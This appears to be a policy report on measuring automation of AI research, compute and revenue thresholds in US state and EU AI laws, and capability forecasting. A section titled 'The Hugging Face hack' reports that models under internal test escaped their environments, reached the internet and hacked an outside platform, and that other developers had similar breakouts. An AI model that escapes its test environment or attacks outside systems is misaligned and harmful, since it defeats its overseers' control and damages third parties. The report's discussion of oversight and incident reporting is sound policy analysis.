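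They also argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had suggested. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors OpenAI listed for its o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's most involved researchers with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249. DeepSeek's median h-index (the largest number h for which someone has h papers with at least h citations each) was slightly higher than OpenAI's, at 7 against 6.

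The study is also limited because not all the authors were researchers. DeepSeek's V3 report lists 197 authors, of whom 30 worked only on annotating data and 17 on business and compliance. The first paper named 53 people in such supporting roles but did not count them as authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers. An author count can therefore grow because a company has started crediting more of its staff as authors.

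The catalogue may also confuse people who share a name. It listed 15 authors as currently affiliated with US institutions, including a children's hospital and a pharmaceutical company. Some may be collaborators, but others seem more likely to be cases of mistaken identity. The data are thinnest for junior staff, since the ten profiled authors without a known affiliation averaged only 4.4 published works.

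In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart published an update through the Hoover Institution that added two papers and raised the number of authors to 356. The share with entirely Chinese careers barely changed, at 53.5% of the 271 with known affiliations. Median citations rose from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers had cited DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. The success of DeepSeek's models therefore explains part of the increase, which makes citations less useful for predicting success. The update also gives the core group's earlier median as roughly 700, while the original study gave 501. Changes in the catalogue or in the group's membership might explain the difference, but a measure that varies this much is a poor basis for a legal duty.

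Even a perfect list of researchers would not show who contributed most. The R1 paper names 18 core contributors and 176 others, but does not say how much of the result was due to the 18. The transformer paper had eight authors, and a headcount of Google in 2017 would not have singled them out.

### Employees as witnesses

Employees can also provide evidence about the other inputs and about people's intentions, which chip logs and power meters can't record. They may know that a job in the compute log has the wrong label, that someone changed a figure before sending it to a regulator, that managers skipped a test to meet a deadline, or that a project is missing from the list the auditors received.

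California's SB 53 protects some of these witnesses. Since January 2026, developers covered by the law may not retaliate against certain employees who report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, pointed out in August 2026 that the protection could extend to reports about automated AI research.

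The main weakness is that SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs may know more about a company's compute than anyone on its safety team and still not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities. But a company can hand most of its research to AI systems without breaking any law, so an employee who reported this might have no protection.

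Federal protection was still only a proposal when IFP described the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in August 2026. The bill, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security.

IFP also describes two bills that would require reports from the companies themselves. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover models that a company uses only internally, including any shown to substantially speed up or automate AI research. These requirements would also help whistleblowers, because an employee who knew a report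 was false would have a violation to disclose.

Some employees have already spoken publicly. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. That July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. The signatories wrote that companies were close to fully automating their research but, as IFP notes, gave no specific justification.

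Statements like these are good evidence of what insiders believe, but an outsider can't check a belief the way an inspector can check a chip count. Witnesses are more useful to a regulator when they point to something it can examine, such as a particular cluster or an altered file.

### A test of research judgement

To replace a researcher, an AI system must be able to write and run code, choose worthwhile experiments, and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models could design and interpret experiments as well as human experts. Its eight open-ended research tasks covered areas such as choosing pre-training data and fine-tuning models. The participant, human or AI, described experiments and interpreted the results. For every participant, the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single H100. Each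 attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever came first.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. A model that needed 20 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40 would score 2.

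Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is equivalent to matching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123 including salary, about 32 times as much.

The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But their final results relative to the expert's, ignoring the compute used, doubled about every 15 months throughout. The recent change is therefore mainly in how quickly the models reach a good result.

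The tasks were easier than real research in one important way, because participants could quickly get a reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, the score of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The strongest human participants repeated experiments to check whether a small improvement was luck, but another model, Fable 5.1, rarely did. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the human submissions did either.

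TasteVal also doesn't test which problems a researcher chooses to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models to judge 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Models may therefore be able to take over running a research project well before they can decide which projects a company should pursue.

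That would already weaken the link between headcount and progress. A company could keep the same staff and chips, switch to a better model for designing its experiments, and get results that used to take twice the compute. Neither its payroll nor its chip-hours would show the change.

Automation could also leave fewer people who witness the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), warns that if companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could make the decisions with few checks. But AI systems produce extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, provided that someone independent can read the logs.

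### Figures that could reveal automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their research and what effects this has. Many are performance tests, staff surveys or counts of safety incidents. The table covers the four that most directly concern inputs.

| Metric | What a change could mean | Feasibility for companies | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
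| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Fewer researchers could mean more automation | Relatively straightforward | Combining existing data |
| Division of compute among research activities | More internal use of trained models could mean more automation | Relatively straightforward | Systems to classify uses |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A rising share could mean that AI is replacing staff | Relatively straightforward | Calculating and reporting it |
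| How researchers divide their time | More or less time spent checking AI work | Somewhat more effort | Time-tracking software and privacy protections |

Each of these figures is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on researchers, so compute makes up 75% of the total. If it doubles its spending on compute and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 86%. The extra money might pay to run AI systems that do research, but it might equally pay for a bigger training run or cover higher chip prices.

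The split between internal and external use is more informative, because AI systems doing research for a company add to its internal use. It is also easier to audit than a division by purpose, which is the weakest part of Dean and Larsen's proposed compute disclosures. A company can usually tell from the account whether a query came from a customer or its own staff. But internal use also includes work other than research, such as accountants summarising invoices, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If internal use grew while the number of researchers fell and new models kept appearing at the same rate, automation would be a likely explanation.

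Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start estimating headcount and the division of compute from public sources, though the DeepSeek studies show that such headcounts can be rough. They suggest that governments collect the two compute metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. IFP would like companies to publish more direct evidence that only they have, such as how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, and how often a human reviews each type of task.

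### Proposals to report or cap automated research

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed requiring AI companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had described how such a requirement could work. Developers would report to the federal government every quarter, much as listed companies report to the US securities regulator, and would have four business days to disclose any material change in the level of automation between reports.

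The main figure would be the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each category of research. Developers' estimates of how many human hours the AI had replaced would only supplement it. This order is sensible because the estimates need an exchange rate between human and AI work. If the three-month doubling in TasteVal continued, a rate set one January would be off by a factor of 16 by the next. But the compute share would stay the same if a better model did more useful research with the same chips.

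Developers would also report how much of the AI's work humans had checked and whether they could check it properly. A reviewer who approves 500 outputs in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so ARI's test of meaningful oversight covers the volume and speed of the work as well as whether there is a reviewer.

Reporting these figures could expose trade secrets. A rival that knew how much compute a company gave to automated research could learn something about its strategy. To prevent this, ARI would keep the filings confidential, exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests, and require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. As a result, independent researchers couldn't check most of the figures.

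IFP takes almost the opposite approach. It thinks companies should publish most of this information, because leading developers in the United States and China probably already know the general technical facts, and because the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some new breakthroughs. But IFP opposes legally requiring companies to disclose these metrics and would reserve mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. Experience with voluntary disclosure is discouraging, since participation in the Foundation Model Transparency Index has fallen.

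Cost is a smaller problem for the largest companies. Classifying jobs and tracking reviews would take staff and software, but ARI would cover only developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would also need experts to interpret the filings. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a blueprint from a leading developer that would make CAISI the main government institution for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

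California may go further than measurement. On 18 November 2026, the state recommended transparency into automated AI research and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

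To enforce a cap, California would need a quantity to limit. The phrase "without human input" doesn't provide one, and a company could easily avoid the cap if one employee's approval counted as input. A limit on the share of compute used for autonomous research would be easier to check, but it would let a company with twice as many chips do twice as much autonomous research. A fixed limit on chip-hours would avoid that problem, but the state would have to keep lowering it as models improved, just as it would with a training-compute threshold.

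## Laws that use an input to decide who must report

Legislators have to decide which AI companies must report, and they have to do so before anyone has tested those companies' models. The European Union and three US states use training compute to decide, and the states combine it with a company's revenue. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the states' threshold. In December 2026, a disclosure from Anthropic suggested that the states' threshold misses some of the most capable models.

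### From an executive order to four laws

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the federal government about the training run, how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, which was still too high to cover a model like AlphaFold 2. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most state bills still use 10²⁶ FLOP as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS.

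The EU AI Act has two compute thresholds. Developers of general-purpose models above 10²³ FLOP have basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts.

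California has a single compute threshold and divides the developers above it by revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a general-purpose model for which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the company releases such a model, it must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

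A frontier developer must do more if its gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk for each new frontier model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally.

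New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, ended up with the same compute and revenue criteria, according to CSIS. Illinois went further with SB 315, mainly by requiring a yearly independent audit of whether large developers comply. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York.

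| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP for the main duties | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Other criteria | The AI Office can designate smaller models | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Usual time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
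| Independent audit | Not required, though the code calls for outside evaluation | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Main enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Status | Enforcement began in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025 | In force from January 2027 |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

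All four laws rely on developers' own compute figures. The EU at least requires developers to report theirs to the Commission. In California, a developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ FLOP and doesn't have to publish its total. That could lead to the same "null compliance" that New York saw with an earlier AI rule.

The federal government has relied on cooperation instead. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release. CAISI, the federal testing centre, also has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Because participation is voluntary, the framework needs no threshold, but it also places no duties on companies that stay out.

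### How many models pass each threshold

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (both 90% confidence intervals). Crowell & Moring cite another projection, in which about 30 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 do by 2030.

The count so far is much lower. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's database had three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. To reach even the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast, developers would have to add nearly three models a month above 10²⁵, including more than one above 10²⁶, until the end of 2028. That is still possible, because Kumar and Manning expected the number of models added to grow each year.

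The count could also be low because Epoch AI lacks estimates for many models. The three models it listed above 10²⁶ were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If the list was complete, neither Anthropic nor Google had trained a model above the American threshold, even though both were among the leading developers.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, giving a regulator a much steadier workload than a fixed threshold would. But a competitor may keep the size of the largest run secret, so developers could know whether they were above the threshold only if a regulator collected everyone's totals and announced the current figure.

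### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute the company used to train its Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. The models below 10²⁶ FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese press report on his statement.

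McCandlish did not give totals for individual models, so it is unclear which ones were below the threshold, and the most powerful may have been above it. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Fable having taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN also reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't seem low merely because Anthropic left out post-training.

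The disclosure matters for SB 53 because a model below 10²⁶ FLOP isn't legally a "frontier model", however capable it is. Anthropic therefore had no duty under that law to publish a transparency report when it released most of its 2026 models. If even one of its models was above the threshold, the company was still a frontier developer, but model-specific duties would apply only to that model.

McCandlish attributed many recent capability gains to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI systems did more of the work of finding them. He therefore argued that regulators should look at what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of training runs. His view fits the evidence that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling quickly. But without totals for each model, nobody can use the disclosure to calculate how much of Anthropic's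 progress came from algorithms.

McCandlish had access to Anthropic's own figures, and he acknowledged that publishing them had a competitive downside. The statement also suits Anthropic because it presents the company as more efficient than its rivals. California's regulator has no reported totals for comparing the companies.

### The Hugging Face hack

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack even though California's SB 53 didn't require it to. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the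 first rogue AI hacks*).

McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the hack outside the rules, but SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident was probably an obstacle too. Most of the definition depends on physical injury or catastrophic harm (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage). A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A hack that only exposed confidential data could fall outside this definition even if the model had taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

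OpenAI's proposed amendment would address this problem more directly by extending SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and requiring developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules would lower the compute threshold but keep most of SB 53's definition of an incident. It would cover the theft of model weights even if no one was hurt, but loss of control would still count only if it caused death or injury. The lower threshold might therefore not have made the hack reportable either.

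California's November recommendations followed what the Governor described as dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The recommendations call for broader incident reporting and for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Together, these changes could alert the state to an incident before a model is released, which lowering the compute threshold alone would not do.

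### The dispute over a lower threshold

Anthropic described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ and applying the rules only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

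David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, so rules meant for advanced AI would reach much less capable systems. Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily, which could give them an advantage.

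The cost of a training run partly supports this objection. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, or roughly $14 million at the $2 per chip-hour used for Olmo 3. A well-funded start-up could afford that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP alone therefore excludes far fewer companies than one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

However, the objection leaves out the financial criteria in Anthropic's June proposal. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. The table shows how the rules would apply to three hypothetical developers that sell their models in both the EU and California.

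| Developer | Largest model | Annual revenue, all from AI | AI research spending | EU | California | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $50 million | $200 million | Main duties | No duties | No duties |
| New laboratory with few sales | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $20 million | $2 billion | Main duties | Basic duties | Full duties |
| Large company with efficient models | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $5 billion | $3 billion | Main duties | No duties | Full duties |

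Sacks's concern applies more to the EU rule than to Anthropic's proposal, because the EU imposes its main duties on the start-up regardless of revenue. It would also apply to an American law that adopted the lower compute threshold without the financial criteria. His comparison with leading models looks weaker after McCandlish's disclosure, because if some frontier models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold.

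Supporters of a high threshold can point to the legislature's aim in SB 53, which was to track the frontier of AI "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. A compute threshold protects small developers without adding much risk only while dangerous models remain expensive to train, and the cost of training them has been falling.

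Other critics would base the rules on capability. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024, he wrote that focusing on the most expensive models could create "a false sense of security" and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In November 2026, his administration recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" includes companies with very small models, legislators may still want to exempt them, and a compute threshold is one of the easiest exemptions to write.

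### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is unusually easy to verify because customers and banks also keep records of the payments. If a customer pays $1 million for access to a model, an auditor can ask the customer or either side's bank to confirm it. Companies must also follow established accounting standards, and executives can face penalties for false accounts. When a developer trains a model on its own chips, no customer or bank has a matching record of the FLOP used.

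Company accounts provide other checks. Managers may want to exaggerate revenue to impress investors but have reason to understate taxable income. An authority that receives both sets of figures can investigate the differences. Private companies often don't publish their accounts, but a regulator could require an audited statement without developing new measuring equipment.

Even so, legislators have to define revenue carefully. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps 20%. The developer's revenue is above the $500 million threshold if it records the full $600 million in sales, but below it if it records only the $480 million it receives. SB 53 specifies gross revenue, but the accounting rules on which party is the seller can still determine how much of the payment counts.

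Anthropic's criterion is harder to check because it counts only revenue from AI. A company that sells only access to models can use its total revenue, but one that adds AI to a search engine or office software has to decide how much of its advertising or subscription income comes from AI, and competent accountants could disagree about the amount. California avoids this problem by counting all revenue of a company and its affiliates. The company must also have a model above the compute threshold, so revenue from unrelated business isn't enough to make it a large frontier developer.

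Revenue also lags behind technical progress. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 doesn't face the heavier duties until 2028. A new laboratory could train a leading model before it has any customers. The second developer in the table has the largest model of the three and the lowest revenue.

A research spending criterion would cover that laboratory, because it spends the money before sales begin. Salaries and cloud bills are well documented. But companies usually record the cost of purchased chips gradually, as the chips lose value, so a company that owns its chips can report a different annual cost from one that rents the same capacity. The company also has to separate AI research from other work. This classification problem is milder than the one in compute audits, because an accountant has to decide only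 whether a project was AI research, not whether it improved capabilities.

A company that earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on AI research would fall outside Anthropic's proposal. Its research budget could pay for more than 60 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at $14 million each. Most of the money would go to staff, experiments and other costs, but a small part of it would be enough to train a model above the compute threshold.

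Michigan's H.B. 4668 counts spending on compute instead. According to CSIS, a developer would be covered if it spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on developing models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the sponsors had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, since its reported cost was only about $6 million. The yearly total could capture the failed experiments that the EU leaves out of training compute. But the same budget buys more compute when chip prices fall, so lawmakers would have to keep adjusting the thresholds.

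Revenue thresholds have still become common. The mandatory duties in a federal draft bill of June 2026 apply mainly to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The amount partly reflects political compromise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's sponsors raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

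A proposed ballot measure submitted to the California Attorney General would use headcount as part of its definition of a covered company. One way for a company to meet the measure's California requirement is to have at least 100 people in the state whose main work involves frontier AI research, development, safety or deployment. The company can choose how to describe their work, and could fall below the threshold by replacing some of them with AI systems.

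None of these financial or staffing figures shows what a model can do. Of two companies with the same revenue, one could own a harmless chatbot and the other a model capable of serious cyberattacks. Financial figures are more useful for deciding which companies can afford to run tests, publish reports and pay an auditor.

### Capability tests and designation

A capability test is hard to use as the first trigger for a law, because someone has to test the model before knowing whether the law applies to it. Developers who run the tests themselves can choose tests and tools that keep the score low. A regulator would first have to learn that the model exists and get access to it, which requires some simpler reporting rule.

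Capability can play a larger part once the law covers a company. Anthropic proposes that covered developers publish a detailed report when a new model is materially more capable in one of four risk areas than any covered model they have released. The areas are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The size of a company and its training runs would determine whether it has to perform the tests, and the results would help determine what it has to publish. Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may become appropriate as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

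Pre-training loss is another possible measure, and it doesn't require agreement on a set of tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pre-training loss doesn't include the effect of reinforcement learning, so a law based on loss alone would miss much of the recent progress from post-training.

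The EU's AI Office can designate a model as belonging to the highest-risk class even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act lists factors the office should consider, including the model's size, its test results and how many people or businesses use it. The office could therefore regulate a small but dangerous model without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

The US government acted quickly against two particular models on 12 June 2026, when it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. It didn't need a compute threshold because it already knew about the models, and Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. It would have been harder to act against a model that a company used only internally and had told no one about.

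Designation also gives developers less certainty, because they can calculate whether a planned training run will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP but can't predict how officials will judge the finished model. Published criteria and a right to challenge the decision would reduce this problem but would take time. The authority would need enough technical staff to recognise a dangerous model among the many below the threshold.

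An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the sponsors removed that power, and California adopted a fixed threshold. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline. The department has been collecting public comments on all three definitions through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

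## Forecasting from inputs, and the progress they miss

Any law with a fixed threshold depends on a guess about what models above and below it will be able to do in a few years. Forecasters often make that guess by projecting the inputs. They estimate how fast training compute is growing and how fast developers are getting more out of it, multiply the two rates, and use past models to judge how capable the resulting models would be.

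### From growth rates to a capability score

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the efficiency with which developers use it has grown two- to sixfold a year. Effective compute therefore grows 10- to 30-fold a year, or 100- to 900-fold over two years.

Efficiency, which is much harder to observe than compute, accounts for nearly all of that ninefold spread. If compute grew anywhere from four- to sixfold a year, its total growth over two years would vary only by a factor of 2.25. The two- to sixfold range for efficiency is itself fairly narrow. With the three- to sixtyfold range that Barnett cites, effective compute would grow between 225- and 90,000-fold in two years.

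Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over that period, each tenfold increase corresponded to about 14 points. If it grew 30-fold a year, each tenfold increase corresponded to about 9.5 points.

While both inputs keep growing at their old rates, either figure gives 28 points over two years, which is the same forecast as extending the trend in the index. The inputs add information only when the growth rate of one of them is about to change.

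Training compute may be such a case, because the largest runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips.

| Input | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest models | About 5-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Size of training datasets | About 2.5-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| AI computing capacity added each quarter | About 2.5-fold | Epoch AI |
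| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | About 4-fold | Epoch AI |
| Efficiency of training | 2- to 6-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

The figure for added capacity comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the figures for agents and for Anthropic come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows fivefold, that run's share of the world's chips doubles every year, which can't go on indefinitely. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the index would rise by about 10 points a year on the low estimate of efficiency and 11 on the high one, assuming each tenfold increase in effective compute still adds the same number of points.

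Over the same year, compute capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, less than the figure for agents. A forecaster who used operations as the unit would have missed much of the growth in how much work AI agents could do.

### Forecasts against results

The trend in the index has already changed once. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with developers' greater use of reinforcement learning. Scores for models without reasoning training continued to rise more slowly, by about 6 points a year. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete, also began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

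In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, which Bogaart and colleagues say is above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. As a rough check, adding 14 points a year to the 137 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024 gives 167, and adding the same rate to the 147 that OpenAI's o3 scored in April 2025 gives 169. Fable 5.2 was therefore about four to six months ahead of the trend. One model is not enough to establish a new trend, and the scores are uncertain.

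People's forecasts did worse than the trend line. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

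| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
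| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers in December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, though the result had not been formally validated by late October |

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

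### Whether the inputs or the link changed

A forecast from inputs can fail because the inputs grew at an unexpected rate or because they stopped producing the same results. Training compute can't explain the change in 2024, when the index sped up from 8 to 15 points a year. With efficiency growing steadily, growth in training compute would have had to jump from fivefold to between 37- and 98-fold a year, and it came nowhere near that.

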